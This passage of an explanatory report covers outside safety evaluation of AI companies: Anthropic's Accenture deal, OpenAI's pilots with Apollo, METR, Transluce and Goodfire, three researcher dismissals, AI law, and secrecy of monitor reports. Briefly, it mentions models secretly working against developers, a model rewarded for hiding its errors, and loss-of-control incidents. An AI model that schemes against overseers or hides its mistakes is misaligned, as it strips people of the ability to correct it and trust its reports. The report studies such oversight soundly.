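Outside testers have also had very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* compares this with the 20 or more business days often needed according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work under. An evaluator already inside the company could begin months before a release.

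Editorial independence would also be a change. OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, showed that outside testers needed the company's approval or worked under non-disclosure agreements when they reported results before a release. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results.

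### Anthropic hires a business partner

Six days after Amodei's proposal, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic promised in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

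Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet, and reports that no company has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture.

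The evaluation fees are probably a smaller problem than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its income. The share would be much larger for Faculty alone. Accenture also works with Anthropic to get other companies to adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was dangerous could damage that business. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

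ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to appoint other evaluators besides Accenture, and that Accenture can work for other AI companies. Anthropic was also talking to METR about METR taking part with its own funding. If METR and Accenture separately examined some of the same questions, readers could see whether Accenture was more lenient.

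Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered those they assess. A rule against doing other business with the company under review would exclude far fewer people than a rule against every personal tie, which might leave nobody competent to do the work.

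### The open letter

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for a "meaningfully independent" evaluator. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, also signed it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three of the conditions: no leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment should depend on its findings.

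Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. It could meet the condition on payment, because the signatories did not object to a company paying its evaluator as long as the findings do not affect the fee. The payment condition leaves a gap, because an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the next contract.

The signatories also wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. By October there were more than 200 signatories.

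A proposal published by Tech Policy Press addresses payment separately. AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. A company could no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. In the Gujarat experiment, however, plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. If each AI company could still choose its evaluator, lenient evaluators would still get more work.

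### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other things, the companies pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies signed it voluntarily.

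Reuters noted that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep its promise by giving METR free access to its offices for a year, or by paying an accounting firm to read its policies for two days. The accord therefore makes some kind of review more likely, but does not make it likely that the review will find anything.

The federal government was also setting up its own reviews. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged him to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to AI systems.

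The coalition's request to publish the framework is modest. The framework contains the mandate for a review, not its findings, so publishing it need not expose any company's secrets. If it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials test for dangerous behaviour or only for usefulness to the government.

### Bargaining over what evaluators can publish

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

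Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

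Anthropic's distinction could matter a great deal for Accenture, the firm with the strongest commercial reason to be lenient. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Accenture will also need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR, which has already published several critical reviews, would not need it.

The companies wanted control because an evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could take the method to a rival, either deliberately or by remembering it in their next job. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

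OpenAI had already tried close supervision in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system. Channel NewsAsia reports that each group sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used an OpenAI computer that never left the building. The computer is a sensible precaution because it protects files while still letting the evaluator read them. But employees will be less candid if an escort can overhear them, so the company would do better to keep escorts out of interviews.

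Banning evaluators from working for two companies could leave too few of them. NPR puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. If the ban applied to whole organisations, and each of the six companies in the accord wanted four evaluators, they would need 24 different organisations. Such a ban would also have prevented METR from examining four companies in one review. Applying the ban only to individuals would give much of the same protection, provided colleagues did not share what they learned.

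Trade secrets are harder to handle because they can also be evidence of danger. The details of how a company rewards a model during training are valuable to competitors, and they may also explain why the model hides its mistakes. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Sending the secret evidence to a regulator, rather than publishing it, would avoid some of these arguments and still give it to someone with the power to act on it.

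Companies can press for their own terms because evaluators can get access only from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Rumman Chowdhury, a former United States science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

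Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that.

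The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

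*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. It generally keeps employment matters private and did not want to debate the details publicly, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

The dismissals could make staff less candid whichever account is right. An OpenAI engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which answers to an evaluator would be safe, and may decide to say very little. Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

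In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and protect open discussion with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. It could make that agreement more useful by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and naming someone to settle doubtful cases in advance. Evaluators could then invite employees at random to confidential interviews and publish the share who accept. A drop in that share after a dismissal would be a sign that employees had become afraid to talk.

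### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

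Several of the agreements concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of attempts and rewards, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions only |
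| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run | One training run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, was still open |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of trained models are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
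| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and training runs | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |

These agreements give access to material that outside testers have rarely seen. An evaluator with only the finished model may find that it lies, but Apollo can examine earlier checkpoints to see when the lying began and check which rewards encouraged it. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

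Within its assigned training run, METR can also decide what to look for and design its own experiments, so OpenAI cannot steer it towards easy questions. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. If dangerous behaviour arose in a different run, METR could miss it even if its work was excellent.

Transluce may get a wider role in 2027. Both sides intend to run a second study of about eight weeks, covering more models and including information about how test results affect release decisions. This information would be valuable because a good test does little for safety if managers release the model whatever the result.

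Goodfire's work is the least like an independent review. thezvi compares it to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Help with finding faults is still useful, and Goodfire's refusal to sell is some evidence that it values its independence. But researchers who help a company debug a model are poorly placed to judge the finished version.

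### Interviews and the attestation rule

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo may suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI. Transluce, too, can speak only to researchers OpenAI approved. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team.

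After the dismissals, an approved list may reassure the people on it that they have permission to talk, but it does not help an engineer who has noticed a problem and is not on the list. Apollo could suggest her name only if it had already heard of her. It would be better to authorise everyone who worked on the models under review and let Apollo choose among them.

Apollo cannot publish what an interviewee reveals, even if it is important, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or there is independent proof. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour about another team, and a reviewer should look for a second source before publishing such a claim.

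This rule causes problems when Apollo's access is limited. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run in May rewarded a model for hiding its errors, but the agreement covers only runs since July. Apollo cannot check the May records, so it depends on OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines and Apollo says so, readers will know that something is missing but may not learn that it concerns a dangerous reward.

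An attestation is still useful because it commits the company to a specific statement that later evidence can disprove, as the journalist's recording disproved MI5's assurances about Agent X. Evaluators could strengthen the rule by publishing how many attestations they requested and how many OpenAI refused, which would show whether refusals were rare or common.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. But a training record can be both valuable and embarrassing, and Apollo cannot judge OpenAI's motive for withholding a document without seeing it. An independent lawyer or engineer with clearance to read the disputed documents could decide such cases without passing the contents to Apollo.

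### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but these agreements do not provide it. As thezvi points out, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, can question only some of the staff and will leave after a short pilot. He also notes that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the leading task in Amodei's proposal.

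All three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalled watching evaluators bargain for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He wrote that he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already publicly promised access, and that nobody had a good answer.

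The three have a dispute with OpenAI, so their view of its motives calls for some caution. But their criticism of the terms doesn't depend on those motives, because the limits are in the announcements.

OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, and they may well satisfy those commitments. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, called the terms for METR extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Apollo described its pilot as a step towards broader rights. The pilots will have been useful practice if the next contracts give METR access to more than one training run and let Apollo choose its interviewees. If the limits stay the same, OpenAI will have replaced a specific promise with a vaguer one that is easier to keep.

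California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents it would never have shown an evaluator, but usually only after the harm has happened.

### Two plans for stricter reviews

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed the review missing from OpenAI's list, which would check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They discuss six practical questions, including who should do the review, what evidence the reviewers may use, how much outsiders should learn and how the results should affect the company's decisions. For each, they suggest a minimal approach, a more ambitious one and a comprehensive one, so that a company can begin with the minimal approach and do more later.

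Possible reviewers include large auditing firms and specialist AI evaluators. Auditors are good at finding out whether staff followed a procedure, but may not notice that a test of an AI model was badly designed. Specialists can judge the test but may have little experience of tracing who approved what, so a joint team would cover both. The options for disclosure range from no disclosure to a detailed report.

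A compliance review can be quite simple. For example, a company's rules might forbid staff to use a new model internally until a safety team has signed off its safeguards. A reviewer could pick 20 models at random and compare each one's approval date with its date of first use. If the company skips the approval one time in ten, the reviewer has about an 88% chance of catching at least one case. The reviewer needs to see dates and signatures, which reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models.

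Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that even a review like this costs money, creates security risks and could damage the company's reputation. The risk to reputation is also why the review might work. The review's main weakness is that a company can pass by writing undemanding rules.

Brundage and colleagues go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards, so a company could not pass just by following its own weak rules. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. Each higher level requires stronger evidence, and at the highest, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive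 them.

Such a scale would help readers of the November reports. Apollo and Transluce will work for limited periods on material that OpenAI has agreed to provide, which puts their pilots nearer the bottom of the scale than the top. Readers could not tell this from a headline such as "independent experts found no sabotage". If the result were reported with a low assurance level, they would know that the experts could not rule out deception.

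The highest level may not yet be achievable. To catch a company determined to deceive them, auditors would need to confirm that they had seen all its models and computers, including any it had not mentioned. The Frontier Model Forum describes even ordinary outside assessment as a young field with few organisations able to do it rigorously and securely. That is the view of the companies under review, but evaluators who spoke to NPR were similarly cautious about their own methods.

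### Law in Europe, New York and California

Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union has gone some way towards this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause very large-scale harm. They can skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

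The company chooses the evaluator. It also sends the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model and any reports from outside evaluators that it can share. The code (European Commission, 2025) puts this information under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive details.

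Unlike OpenAI's agreements, this arrangement includes a regulator that regularly receives the company's account and can demand more information. However, the AI Office may know only what the company and its chosen evaluator reported. A company can also decline to sign the code, and NPR describes outside evaluation in Europe as a recommendation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies more on publication. Like California's SB 53, it requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It does not require them to hire outside evaluators. A company that does can keep the full report private, and the public may see only the company's description. A developer that used no outside evaluators must say so, and may hire some to avoid embarrassment.

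Two California bills deal with the reviewers. One of these, SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. They would examine developers in detail and send a less detailed report to the attorney general and the legislature each year. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits by people harmed by their AI. This would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on how strictly the attorney general chose and supervised the certifiers.

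AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it. Auditors would give their reports to the companies that hired them. The 2025 draft would not require any company to have an audit or give auditors a right to see its models. But a company's customers and other evaluators could use the register to check whether the state had received complaints about an auditor, if the register showed them, before deciding to rely on the auditor's work.

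## Does a confidential review need public accountability to be legitimate?

Most arrangements for reviewing AI companies keep the full findings from the public, as most reviews of banks and nuclear plants do. Such a review is lawful if the reviewer and the overseer stay within their powers. People accept it if they are willing to rely on it, but whether they are right to do so depends on how good the review is and whether anyone would find out if it were bad.

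The answers can differ, as they do for the invented laboratory. Its board can lawfully keep the engineers' report to itself, and the neighbours may be satisfied with a notice saying that experts have inspected the alarms. But if the chair has ignored the report, the neighbours' trust is misplaced, and no one would discover this by checking the law or polling the neighbours.

### Who has to answer to whom?

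Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens (2005) adds that the forum can be a particular person or agency, or something less tangible, such as the general public.

By this definition, a confidential review can make an organisation fully accountable to its overseer. The laboratory's managers have to explain the false log entries to the board, which can question and dismiss them. The neighbours take no part in this, but they could still be protected if the overseer answers to them or to their representatives. A regulator usually does, through a minister or a legislature, but the chair of a private company's board may not.

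Publishing the report would inform the neighbours, but they would still need someone who can question the board and someone who can punish it. Journalists can ask questions and embarrass people, which seems to have been enough for some Wisconsin hospitals, but only a regulator or a court can close a laboratory.

### The case for publication

Some people can choose whom to rely on. A patient can ask about a surgeon's record before an operation, and a large depositor can move money to another bank. The families beside the laboratory had no say in which viruses it keeps or who chairs its board, and nobody asked them whether they were willing to rely on the chair's judgement. If the chair reads that seven alarm tests never took place and does nothing, the families bear the risk.

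A laboratory's neighbours also have no good way to notice when its overseer ignores findings. The overseer may be captured, meaning that it has come to serve the organisation it supervises, or it may just be passive. Suppose a serious accident happens in 1% of years at laboratories whose overseers act on findings, and in 5% of years at those whose overseers ignore them. A laboratory with a good overseer then has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and one with a bad overseer still has about a 60% chance. The neighbours can therefore infer little about the overseer from ten years without a serious accident.

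Openness might also make capture less likely. According to the Independent Institute, Brian Kogelmann accepts in *Secret Government*, a book mostly about the costs of openness, that openness may stop interest groups from taking control of government for their own benefit.

Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this test is hypothetical, so an official might pass it while keeping the action itself secret. The philosopher David Luban replies that, in practice, officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they face a real prospect of it.

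These are strong reasons for letting outsiders check the overseer, but weaker ones for publishing whole reports. To judge whether the chair acted, an outsider needs to know when the repair was made more than what the technician said about the shift supervisor.

### The case against publication

Voters can judge a defence minister without reading the war plans, by looking at results, how the minister answers questions and what opponents say. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, writing in Lawfare, argues that a democratic society can surely authorise its representatives to keep secrets, and so rejects the presumption that secrecy is illegitimate. On this view, the neighbours have agreed to rely on a regulator in the same way they have agreed to most other laws.

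Requiring publication may also lead reviewers to put less in writing. Veronica Root Martinez is an American law professor who studies monitors, the outsiders who oversee a company's reforms after misconduct. In Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023), she predicts that if monitors had to publish their reports, the reports would change significantly or disappear. Monitors might brief the company and the government orally instead. The public would then learn nothing more, and there would be no written report to show later what the monitor had known.

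Her prediction is plausible, since American bank regulators wrote longer and less readable orders once the public could see them. But the comparison with a defence minister works only if voters have some results to judge. When disasters are rare, voters may not see any results until after the damage is done. Anyone who wants to keep the findings secret therefore has to offer another way to tell an active overseer from a passive one.

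### Debating the secrecy without revealing the secret

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) takes a middle position, arguing that a democracy can justify keeping a secret if the public can debate the decision to keep it. On this view, the laboratory's neighbours would need to be able to debate whether reports about the weak seals on its doors should be secret, for how long, and who should read them, but they would not need to read the reports themselves.

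The 12-month rule for American audit firms meets this condition fairly well, because Congress passed it openly and anyone can propose changing it. The secret direction under which a commissioner oversaw MI5's rules on agents did not meet it, because the public could not read its terms until 2018. OpenAI's contracts with its evaluators fall in between, because the company announced many of the terms, but only after it had agreed to them.

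Thompson's condition is attractive because people can often judge a rule without knowing the secrets it protects. But the debate over the rule may be one-sided. When American regulators received letters in 1985 about whether to publish their orders against banks, few supported publication. The banks knew what the orders contained and had a lot to lose. Depositors who might have benefited had little reason to write, partly because they did not know what was being withheld.

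Officials can also misuse a rule that the public has approved. A legislature might let an agency withhold anything that would help an attacker, and the agency might then use that rule to withhold whatever embarrasses it. Somebody has to check the withheld information against the rule to catch this.

### Who checks the people who know?

Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that lawmakers and judges can oversee the government's secrets effectively, because they often lack the relevant information and cannot easily tell how much harm disclosure would cause. Giving a few legislators access to everything would shift suspicion onto them, because their own conduct would be "shielded from public view" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

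Party rivalry may not help much either. The New Statesman (2013) summarises Sagar's argument that revelations of abuse lead to tighter oversight, which would also restrict the opposition once it took power. Sagar therefore relies on whistleblowers, who disclose wrongdoing publicly rather than leaking it anonymously.

The case of Agent X supports him, because a journalist's notes and recording exposed a falsehood that an official reviewer with full access had accepted. But another official investigation then established who in MI5 had known, so oversight of secrets, though difficult, sometimes works once somebody has a reason to look.

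Random checks could supply that reason without waiting for a whistleblower. Suppose an overseer handles 100 cases and ignores serious findings in five of them. A separate panel that rechecks 30 cases at random has about an 84% chance of picking at least one of the five. The panel could publish how many failures it found without describing them. The panel might also be lenient, but it would have less reason to protect decisions it had not made.

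Sagar's argument also applies less strongly outside government. A president can control almost all the information about a secret operation, but patients and their families can see a hospital's failures, and a laboratory's contractors keep their own invoices. Whistleblowing is still a useful last resort, but it requires someone who knows about the problem to risk their job.

### The White House framework for reviewing AI models

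In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations urged President Trump to publish his framework for reviewing AI models. The organisations ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen, which usually campaigns for stricter regulation. They accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

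This is close to what Thompson's position requires. People knew that a confidential process existed, but without its terms they could not debate which parts needed to be secret. The letter also said that Congress needed the full framework because it was considering its own rules for AI. It warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench them, put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and make capture easier. That arrangement would let the companies under review debate the rules while excluding almost everyone else.

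The request for operational details is the hardest to grant in full. If the government published its exact test questions, developers could train their models to answer them, and a good result would mean much less. It could still publish the kinds of danger it tests for, the results that would lead it to ask for a delay, and the name of the office that decides.

Sagar's objection would remain even if the government published the whole framework. The framework might tell officials to object to the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but the public would not know whether they did. Because companies take part voluntarily, officials might also avoid a confrontation if they could lose early access to the next model. Each year the government could publish the number of models it reviewed, the number with serious problems and the number that companies released before fixing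 those problems. There are so few large developers that readers might guess which company was involved, so the figures might have to cover more than a year.

### Does openness make people accept decisions?

de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) tested whether openness affects acceptance. Participants read vignettes, short invented accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. The accounts differed in how much people could learn about the process, and the researchers compared how willing participants were to accept it.

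People accepted the process more readily when they had some insight into the reasoning, but they did not need "fishbowl transparency", the researchers' term for letting everyone watch the whole process. Decision-makers could meet in private and gain acceptance by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally, close to an ideal of democratic debate. In the abstract of a later version, The Living Library's *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, the researchers call it naive to think that more openness simply produces more legitimacy.

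The effect of openness may also depend on the area of policy, as de Fine Licht (2014) proposed in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) summarises her experiment as suggesting that full openness is more likely to increase trust in routine decisions, such as those about parks and libraries, but may not do so when officials weigh human life or safety against other things. She still thought that some transparency was always better than none.

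High-risk organisations make such trade-offs constantly. The laboratory's board might decide that a second set of alarms would prevent too few infections to justify its £2 million cost. Neighbours who watched that discussion might trust the board less, even if the decision was right.

The experiments are a reason to publish explanations, but they measure acceptance, not whether it was justified. A vignette also has no hidden facts for an official to misrepresent. At the Countess of Chester, the public could read a review that looked complete but did not contain the most important allegation.

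A better experiment for this purpose would give one group a fair summary of a good review and another group an equally fluent summary of a bad one. Half of each group would also see a list of overdue repairs. If 70% of the people who read only a summary accepted the review, whether it was good or bad, the summaries would have produced trust without helping readers judge the review. If the list left acceptance of the good review at 70% but reduced acceptance of the bad one to 40%, it would have helped people decide whether to trust the review they read about.

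### HSBC: a thousand pages under seal

For some time, whether the public should see monitors' reports was a largely academic question. In *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, Martinez (writing as Veronica Root) explains that courts appeared to defer to the US government's view. Two long disputes then forced judges to examine the government's reasons.

The first began with HSBC, an international bank. *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2017) describes how weak controls allowed about $881 million of drug money to pass through the bank, which had also handled payments for organisations under American sanctions. In 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and accept a monitor. In return, the Justice Department put off prosecution for five years and promised to ask the court to drop the charges if the bank complied.

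John Gleeson, the judge who approved the agreement, ordered the department to file public progress reports every quarter. In 2015 he demanded the monitor's own report, which was over a thousand pages long. Hubert Dean Moore, a member of the public, asked to read it. Gleeson agreed to release the main report and the section on the United States, but would have removed employees' identities, information that criminals could use, and references to particular foreign countries.

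The appeals court reversed Gleeson's decision. It held that he had no general power to supervise the agreement, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see. Courts must presume that the Justice Department acts lawfully unless there is evidence otherwise. If the department were ignoring the monitor, outsiders would find that presumption hard to rebut, because the best evidence would probably be in the monitor's report.

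The journalist Jason Leopold and the news company BuzzFeed then sought the report under freedom of information law. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) that the department could withhold every page. Judge Rudolph Contreras had read the report with Gleeson's redactions and considered each harm the department feared.

| Feared harm | What the judge concluded |
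|---|---|
| Criminals could exploit weaknesses described in the report | Gleeson's redactions dealt with most of this, and a few more would deal with the rest |
| Customers could lose confidence in HSBC | The department had not explained why faults from 2015 would still have this effect |
| Staff at banks would be less open with future monitors | This justified withholding findings based on what staff had said, but not routine passages |
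| Foreign regulators would stop cooperating with monitors | This justified withholding the whole report |

The evidence on foreign regulators came partly from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which said that it had expected the entire report to stay confidential, that publication would be a crime under British law, and that it might refuse to share such information in future. Redaction could not solve the problem if releasing even a harmless paragraph would break the promise of confidentiality.

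The judge was more sceptical that disclosure would reduce candour. He doubted that a bank facing prosecution would become "far less" cooperative because part of a report might be published, though he accepted that individual employees would be more guarded. The statements in favour of secrecy came from the department, two regulators and HSBC's lawyer. Nobody had measured how candour changed after a disclosure, and the law required only that the predicted harm be reasonably foreseeable.

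After reading the report, Contreras also wrote that there was "not a hint" that the department was trying to hide embarrassing regulatory failures. This amounts to a redaction statement from someone with no stake in the monitorship, so it is more convincing than the department's own assurance. The plaintiffs appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) listed the case as pending in July, when the Chamber and two banking associations filed a brief supporting secrecy.

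The monitor's full report stayed sealed, but the public had already learned one of its more damaging findings from the department's short quarterly report of April 2015. According to the department, senior managers had inappropriately resisted criticism from HSBC's internal auditors, and one audit report became more favourable to the business as a result. HSBC's leaders sought to reassign those responsible and cut their bonuses.

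### Siemens: the plan is public but the findings are not

Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty in 2008 to breaking American anti-corruption law. Its monitor, Theo Waigel, made more than 150 recommendations over four years and certified each year that Siemens was complying. In 2013 100Reporters, a nonprofit news organisation, asked for the records. The Justice Department eventually released two videos and about 500 pages, many of them redacted, but withheld another 4,293.

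Siemens argued that the reports contained confidential business information. According to Courthouse News, Waigel said that he had promised the company confidentiality and that disclosure would harm his reputation and reduce future monitors' access. A promise of secrecy can thus become a reason to maintain secrecy, even if the reviewer did not need to promise so much.

Contreras, who was also the judge in this case, asked to see one annual report and one work plan setting out what Waigel intended to examine. The department and Siemens had described the work plans as full of details about the business. In *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2018), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he found that the plan mostly described the monitor's activities in general terms. For example, it recorded that Waigel's team had reviewed about 10,000 documents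 and watched more than 20 compliance meetings. Only a section on particular countries and one paragraph on purchasing contained much about Siemens' business.

The judge therefore held that the department had to release most of the final work plans but could withhold most of the annual reports. A summary on the Department of Justice's *100Reporters LLC v. DOJ* (2018) page adds that the names of the monitor's team members were not exempt from release, because their seniority and experience indicated how seriously the government took its job. The names of ordinary employees were exempt because managers might retaliate against them for their disclosures.

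The ruling was only a partial victory for 100Reporters, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), the law firm that represented it, presents it as a victory. Readers could learn how the monitor worked and who did the work, but not most of what he found. Those details would help them judge whether he could have found serious corruption. The case also shows why someone without an interest in secrecy should read a document before accepting claims about how sensitive it is.

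### A short report for the public

In *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes*, Martinez (2023) proposes that monitors write a separate, brief report for the public when their work ends. She told Duke Law that the report would describe what the monitor and the company did and explain why people should or should not trust the company now. The report would name the monitor, who would attest that it was true. It would appear on the websites of both the company and the agency that ordered the monitorship.

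Martinez would prefer Congress to require publication by law but thinks that unlikely. She therefore suggests a disclosure rule from the US stock market regulator and a policy from the White House budget office, which together would cover most companies. Volkswagen's three-year monitorship shows that publication is possible. The company's settlement for cheating on diesel emissions tests required public reports, though Martinez found them longer than she would like.

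A separate report avoids much of the harm that might come from publishing the original. The monitor can still write frankly to the company and the government, and ordinary readers get something they can understand. Martinez accepts that bad news could lead to lawsuits against the company. But the government normally appoints a monitor only after serious misconduct, so the public already has a reason to ask whether the company has changed.

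Her proposal would work less well for continuing dangers. A report published only at the end of a five-year monitorship would not help people who could be hurt in the second year. HSBC's quarterly summaries were more useful in this respect. The monitor would also be describing the success of their own work, perhaps while hoping for another appointment. Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, calls for clearer standards, selection based on expertise and real measures of whether behaviour has changed. Without them, she warns, monitorships could become "costly symbols of accountability".

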